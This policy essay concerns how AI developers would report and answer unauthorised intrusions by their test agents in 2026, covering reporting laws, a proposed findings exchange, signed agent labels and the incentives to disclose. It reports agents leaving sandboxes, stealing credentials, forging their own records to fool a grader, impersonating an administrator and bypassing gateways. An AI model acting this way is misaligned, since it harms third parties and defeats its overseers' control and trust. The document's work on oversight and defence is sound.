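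An unintended intrusion fits this agreement only in part. If OpenAI's agents got close to Anthropic's model weights, Anthropic could share that as a threat, and OpenAI could share what it had learned about its agents' hacking ability. But the agreement is for continuing exchange between members, which the Forum distinguishes from reporting or responding to an incident. The six also don't include Hugging Face or any government that owns a statistics portal.

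It is hard to tell how much the members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of developers by an AI safety nonprofit, calls the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

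Warnings between developers could prevent intrusions. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents getting onto the internet. There is no public sign that they told other developers, and Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If OpenAI had sent other developers a short note in May, warning that agents were getting out and suggesting that they check their sandboxes, Anthropic might have started its search two months earlier.

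Developers also have contacts in government. The main one in the United States is CAISI, which the government's AI Action Plan directs to establish standards for responding to AI incidents, according to Karson and Koh. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the software vulnerabilities that AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could help a hospital fix a flaw before an agent finds it, but its stated subject is flaws, not break-ins.

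The White House also has an unpublished framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Axios reported that officials presented the final copy at a meeting in early August and did not let company representatives scan or photograph it, so the companies are essentially working from memory. That copy contained no process for public incident reporting.

### What a developer must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on reporting AI incidents. It applies to four kinds of "critical safety incidents", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Three of them require harm: theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. None of the known intrusions of 2026 caused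 such harm.

The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply these conditions to the Hugging Face case and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They thought the incident arguably happened outside such a test, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not deception. They were unsure whether there was deception, since nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and they considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

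METR later found that agents had forged some of their own records, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. OpenAI could reply that the agents were fooling an automatic grader and that OpenAI's monitoring logs were intact. The condition about catastrophic risk is as uncertain as before. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer must answer several contested questions before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions.

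| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours from learning of the incident | The state |
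| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, with amendments that bring it closer to California's law and let New York's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline comes from CIO Dive's account of the version she signed in December 2025. Arnold and Llerena report that an Illinois law, SB 315, defines an incident the same way as the New York and California laws.

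The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a company's files would rarely qualify. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more helpful, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, so the prototype that did most of the damage in July may well not count.

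Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July intrusion. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require leading developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

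Proposals differ on how wide the trigger for notification should be. The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions with concrete thresholds, because companies would interpret a vague duty differently and serious reports would be buried among trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report anything likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected behaviour or a security failure. For intrusions, the two aims seem compatible. The trigger "our agent entered a system without permission" is both wide and precise, and a developer can usually tell from its logs whether it has been met, without deciding whether a model deceived anyone.

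### A report to the regulator does not reach the victim

Even under a wider law, developers might not have to notify Hugging Face or Services Australia. The reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report does not have to identify who was affected, and the section contains no duty to notify them. The Office of Emergency Services may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the section does not list victims or foreign governments as recipients.

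A victim also could not obtain the report through a public records request, because the section exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary, but with anonymised and aggregated information. A victim that already knows about an intrusion can file its own report, since the reporting mechanism is open to the public. The Office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

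The Medicare case shows the gap. OpenAI had recorded that break-in by 12 August. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to tell California. It could have met that deadline and still sent its first email to Services Australia on 10 September without breaking SB 53.

European law has the same gap. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with authorities in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A warning could reach the US or Australian government this way, but a company whose servers the agent had entered would still depend on an official to pass it on. Ordinary data breach laws don't help much either. They mostly require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, but that organisation is the victim and cannot report an intrusion it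 has not noticed.

The victim needs a report within hours, because it has passwords to replace and may be deciding whom to blame. A regulator has good reasons to want its own report, because it can compare incidents across companies and see patterns that no victim could, but it doesn't need that report as quickly.

### Proposals since July 2026

No leading developer appears to have publicly proposed a hotline with its competitors or an agreement to notify one another of intrusions. The closest proposal came from a group that most leading developers do not belong to.

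On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. One of these companies had been the victim in July, and another had worked for OpenAI on the investigation. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for controls that keep failing, and publish tests and guidance.

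The draft has the sort of reporting trigger that SB 53 lacks. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any incident in which an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", the draft states, and believing that an environment was simulated would not excuse a member from reporting. These terms would cover Anthropic's and Google's cases as well as OpenAI's.

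Members would tell affected organisations "as soon as possible", send the exchange a first report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data. If the reporting period in the Medicare case had started on 12 August, the report to the exchange would have been due on 18 August. Notice to the victim is the most urgent of these, but it is the only one without a fixed deadline, unless the victim is also a customer.

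SAFE's larger problem is its membership. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were outside the alliance at its launch. Axios counted more than 120 organisations behind the proposal in August, but those three companies' agents account for most of the known intrusions, so a reporting scheme without them would mostly receive reports from victims and bystanders.

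Other proposals cover what happens after a notice. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

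### What a line between developers would need

An incident line needs someone to answer it at night. OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue after the June alert, so the people answering the line would also need instructions on what counts as serious and access to whoever has seen earlier signs. Incident response is one of the four parts of OpenAI's plan to prevent a repetition, and the company says it is centralising the process.

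The two sides also need a shared message format so that neither has to work out what the other means. Karson and Koh suggest that a US–China template could draw on existing work, including the OECD's Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents and the AI Incident Database. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report for flaws in AI models and a central body to sort and distribute these reports. During an intrusion, most of the categories in these formats can wait. The victim needs to send times in UTC, network addresses, account names, and any unusual file names the agent has read, and the developer needs to say whether its agent is still running.

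Stolen credentials were the best clue in July, but a company will hesitate to send its passwords to every developer in the country. It could instead send a hash of each credential, a fixed-length code computed from the credential that is practically impossible to reverse if the credential is long and random. Each developer would then hash the credentials in its agents' files and look for a match. If Hugging Face had circulated hashes of its stolen tokens on 13 July, OpenAI could in principle have found the ones in its agents' files without learning anything about the other tokens. Hashing would not protect short passwords well, because anyone can hash millions of guesses and compare the results.

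The person who receives the message needs authority to stop an agent on suspicion. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping its tests. A developer might fear that a rival would falsely report an intrusion to interrupt an important training run. In that case, it could first cut the agents' connection to outside systems, which protects others with little disruption to the run, and stop the run only if the evidence supports doing so.

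Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, since a sandbox may disappear when its run ends. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took its package server offline on 5 July, and could later reconstruct much of what had happened there. The SAFE draft would require members to keep prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. An agreement between developers could adopt that list unchanged.

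The deadline for a first notice should be separate from the deadline for an explanation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers have to give the cause before anyone has found it. For reports to regulators, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details once the event is over. If developers notify victims in the same way, 24 hours from identifying them seems a reasonable deadline for the first notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, though Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of its agents.

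A victim often doesn't know which developer to call, which is a reason for developers to set up a shared desk that passes each query to every member and collects the answers. The desk should also take calls from non-members. Few of the organisations known to have been hit in 2026 build AI models. The rest include a statistics service, a security company and several open-source projects, and a members-only line would have been useless to them. An open line will attract pranks and mistaken reports, but the desk could screen out most of these by asking for a log extract.

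### Labels that identify an agent's owner

If an agent carried its owner's name and telephone number, a victim would not need to search for the owner. Requests to websites can already include a line of text identifying the program that sent them. A developer could add to that line an identifier for the test run and the address of a staffed desk. A server's owner who saw odd traffic could then contact the desk and quote the identifier.

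Plain text is easy to copy, so an attacker could put OpenAI's label on its own traffic and frame the company. Developers can prevent this by signing each request with a secret key, which lets anyone check the signature against the developer's published key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the secret key. In any dispute, rivals should give an unsigned label very little weight.

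A label is more reliable if a gateway between the sandbox and the internet adds it to everything that passes through, because an agent that writes its own label can leave it out. OpenAI already had a gateway that let some research agents read the web under central controls, and its report lists insufficient attribution of a model's network activity among the risks those controls were meant to address. Website owners could have seen from labels added there where the visits came from.

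However, an agent that breaks rules can bypass the gateway. In July the agents left by another route and worked from an outside base, so a label added at OpenAI's gateway would not have been on their traffic. Some agents have also posed as other people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents on the German wiki made an account that looked like an administrator's by replacing one Latin letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. If agents steal the credentials they find, a developer would also have to keep its signing key out of their reach.

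Labels should work better for mistaken intrusions than for knowing ones, because an agent that thinks everything around it is a simulation has little reason to hide its origin. With labels, the victims of Anthropic's tests would not have had to depend on Anthropic to find them. An agent that deliberately evades controls has to be traced without its help. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a scheme that does this and doesn't require every agent to disclose its operator all the time. That matters because ordinary customers may not want each website to know who sent an agent to read it.

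A missing label would be ambiguous. If honest developers label all their traffic, a victim may take unlabelled traffic as a sign of hostility. But the more thoroughly an agent escapes its developer's control, the less likely it is to label its traffic, so the victim could mistake an accidental intrusion for spying.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

The developer usually knows the intrusion was an accident, and the victim often hasn't noticed it, so confessing creates a problem that might otherwise never arise. Lawyers can use the confession in court, and California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own account of how often it lost control of its agents. Regulators may open investigations, customers may leave, and a listed company's shares may fall. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than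 those that don't.

The decision can be put simply. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing, *H* the cost of being exposed after hiding the intrusion, and *q* the probability of exposure. Hiding costs *qH* on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

*q* > *D* ÷ *H*

If exposure would cost three times as much as disclosure, a developer that cares only about money should disclose when it thinks the chance of exposure, *q*, is above one in three. Legal protection that halved the cost of disclosure would lower this threshold to one in six. Outside researchers and journalists also strengthen the case for disclosure by raising *q*. By October 2026, they had exposed enough cases that a developer could no longer safely assume an old intrusion would stay hidden.

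Competition law is a smaller obstacle, but it gives a cautious legal department a reason to block a notification. Rivals that regularly exchange information about unreleased products may be coordinating their business, and an agreement to halt training together could look like an agreement to restrict supply. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical safeguards for its information exchange, partly to comply with antitrust law, and it limits how recipients may use the information. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That should easily cover a message listing stolen credentials and network addresses, but one describing what an unreleased model can do needs more care.

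Members may also fear that privately warning another developer will oblige them to report the incident to a regulator. The Forum advises against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers such reporting, because companies would then share less. This concern is sensible for general lessons about models, but it is a poor reason to withhold a warning from someone whose passwords an agent has stolen.

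### What aviation offers

SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report dangerous situations confidentially, and NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

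Pilots therefore benefit from reporting, but SAFE's members would not. Axios notes that the draft has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that volunteer damaging details. The alliance is counting on security specialists' habit of sharing information about threats. An Nvidia security official said there had been "very little pushback", but the companies involved had little to disclose.

A private alliance could not offer developers the same protection. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because the FAA itself would impose the penalty. A developer fears private lawsuits and enforcement by several states' attorneys general, and only legislation could restrain all of them. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but does not grant immunity, and it allows the Attorney General to pass the reports on.

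The NASA system is also hard to apply to intrusions because the victim needs to know whose agent was responsible, whereas a near miss between two aircraft can teach others without anyone knowing which aircraft were involved. With so few leading developers, even an anonymised account might be easy to recognise. The system is better suited to warning signs such as the May messages on OpenAI's package server, when no outsider was yet known to have been harmed and other developers could have learned from the mistake.

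For intrusions that reach a victim, a narrower protection would make more sense. The law could bar regulators from using the notice itself as evidence for a penalty, but only if the developer notifies the victim promptly and keeps its logs. The victim would still be free to recover its losses. Recklessness should probably remain punishable, since a company could otherwise run careless tests and avoid penalties by reporting each intrusion.

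Aviation handles accidents separately, through investigators who examine the wreckage and flight recorders. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and has access to everything it does, is "the flight recorder". The comparison is useful, but agents in the July test forged some of their own records, which an aircraft cannot do, so the trustworthy copy has to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

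### Whether Chinese developers could take part

All six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot are American or belong to American groups. The Forum says it wants to include other frontier companies but has not named any. SAFE invites comments from anyone through a public website, so a Chinese developer could join the discussion, but it might be less willing to send confidential accounts of its failures to an exchange where government agencies, presumably including American ones, would be observers.

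Chinese law limits what a developer could say. Under rules that took effect in 2021, companies must report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the July agents had been Chinese, their developer could have told JFrog about the flaw in its server but could not have explained it to Hugging Face. It could presumably have told Hugging Face that its credentials had been stolen. An American developer's lawyers would want to be sure that a technical message to Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, did not break export rules, because Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies since January 2025.

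Chinese companies cooperate on related matters. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison lists Zhipu as a founding member, alongside Huawei, of a Chinese working group on trusted connections between agents. If that group and its American counterparts adopted compatible labels, a website owner in either country could at least read the name on a foreign agent's label.

Full membership of a shared exchange seems unlikely given current relations, but a first notice requires much less. Each developer could publish a contact that someone answers at all hours, in English and Chinese, and promise to reply within a day to any message containing a log extract. No company would have to join an exchange, describe its models or reveal a flaw. In a dispute between rivals, a developer would probably want its government's permission before replying, so the governments could agree in advance that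 a factual reply about a stray agent does not need it.
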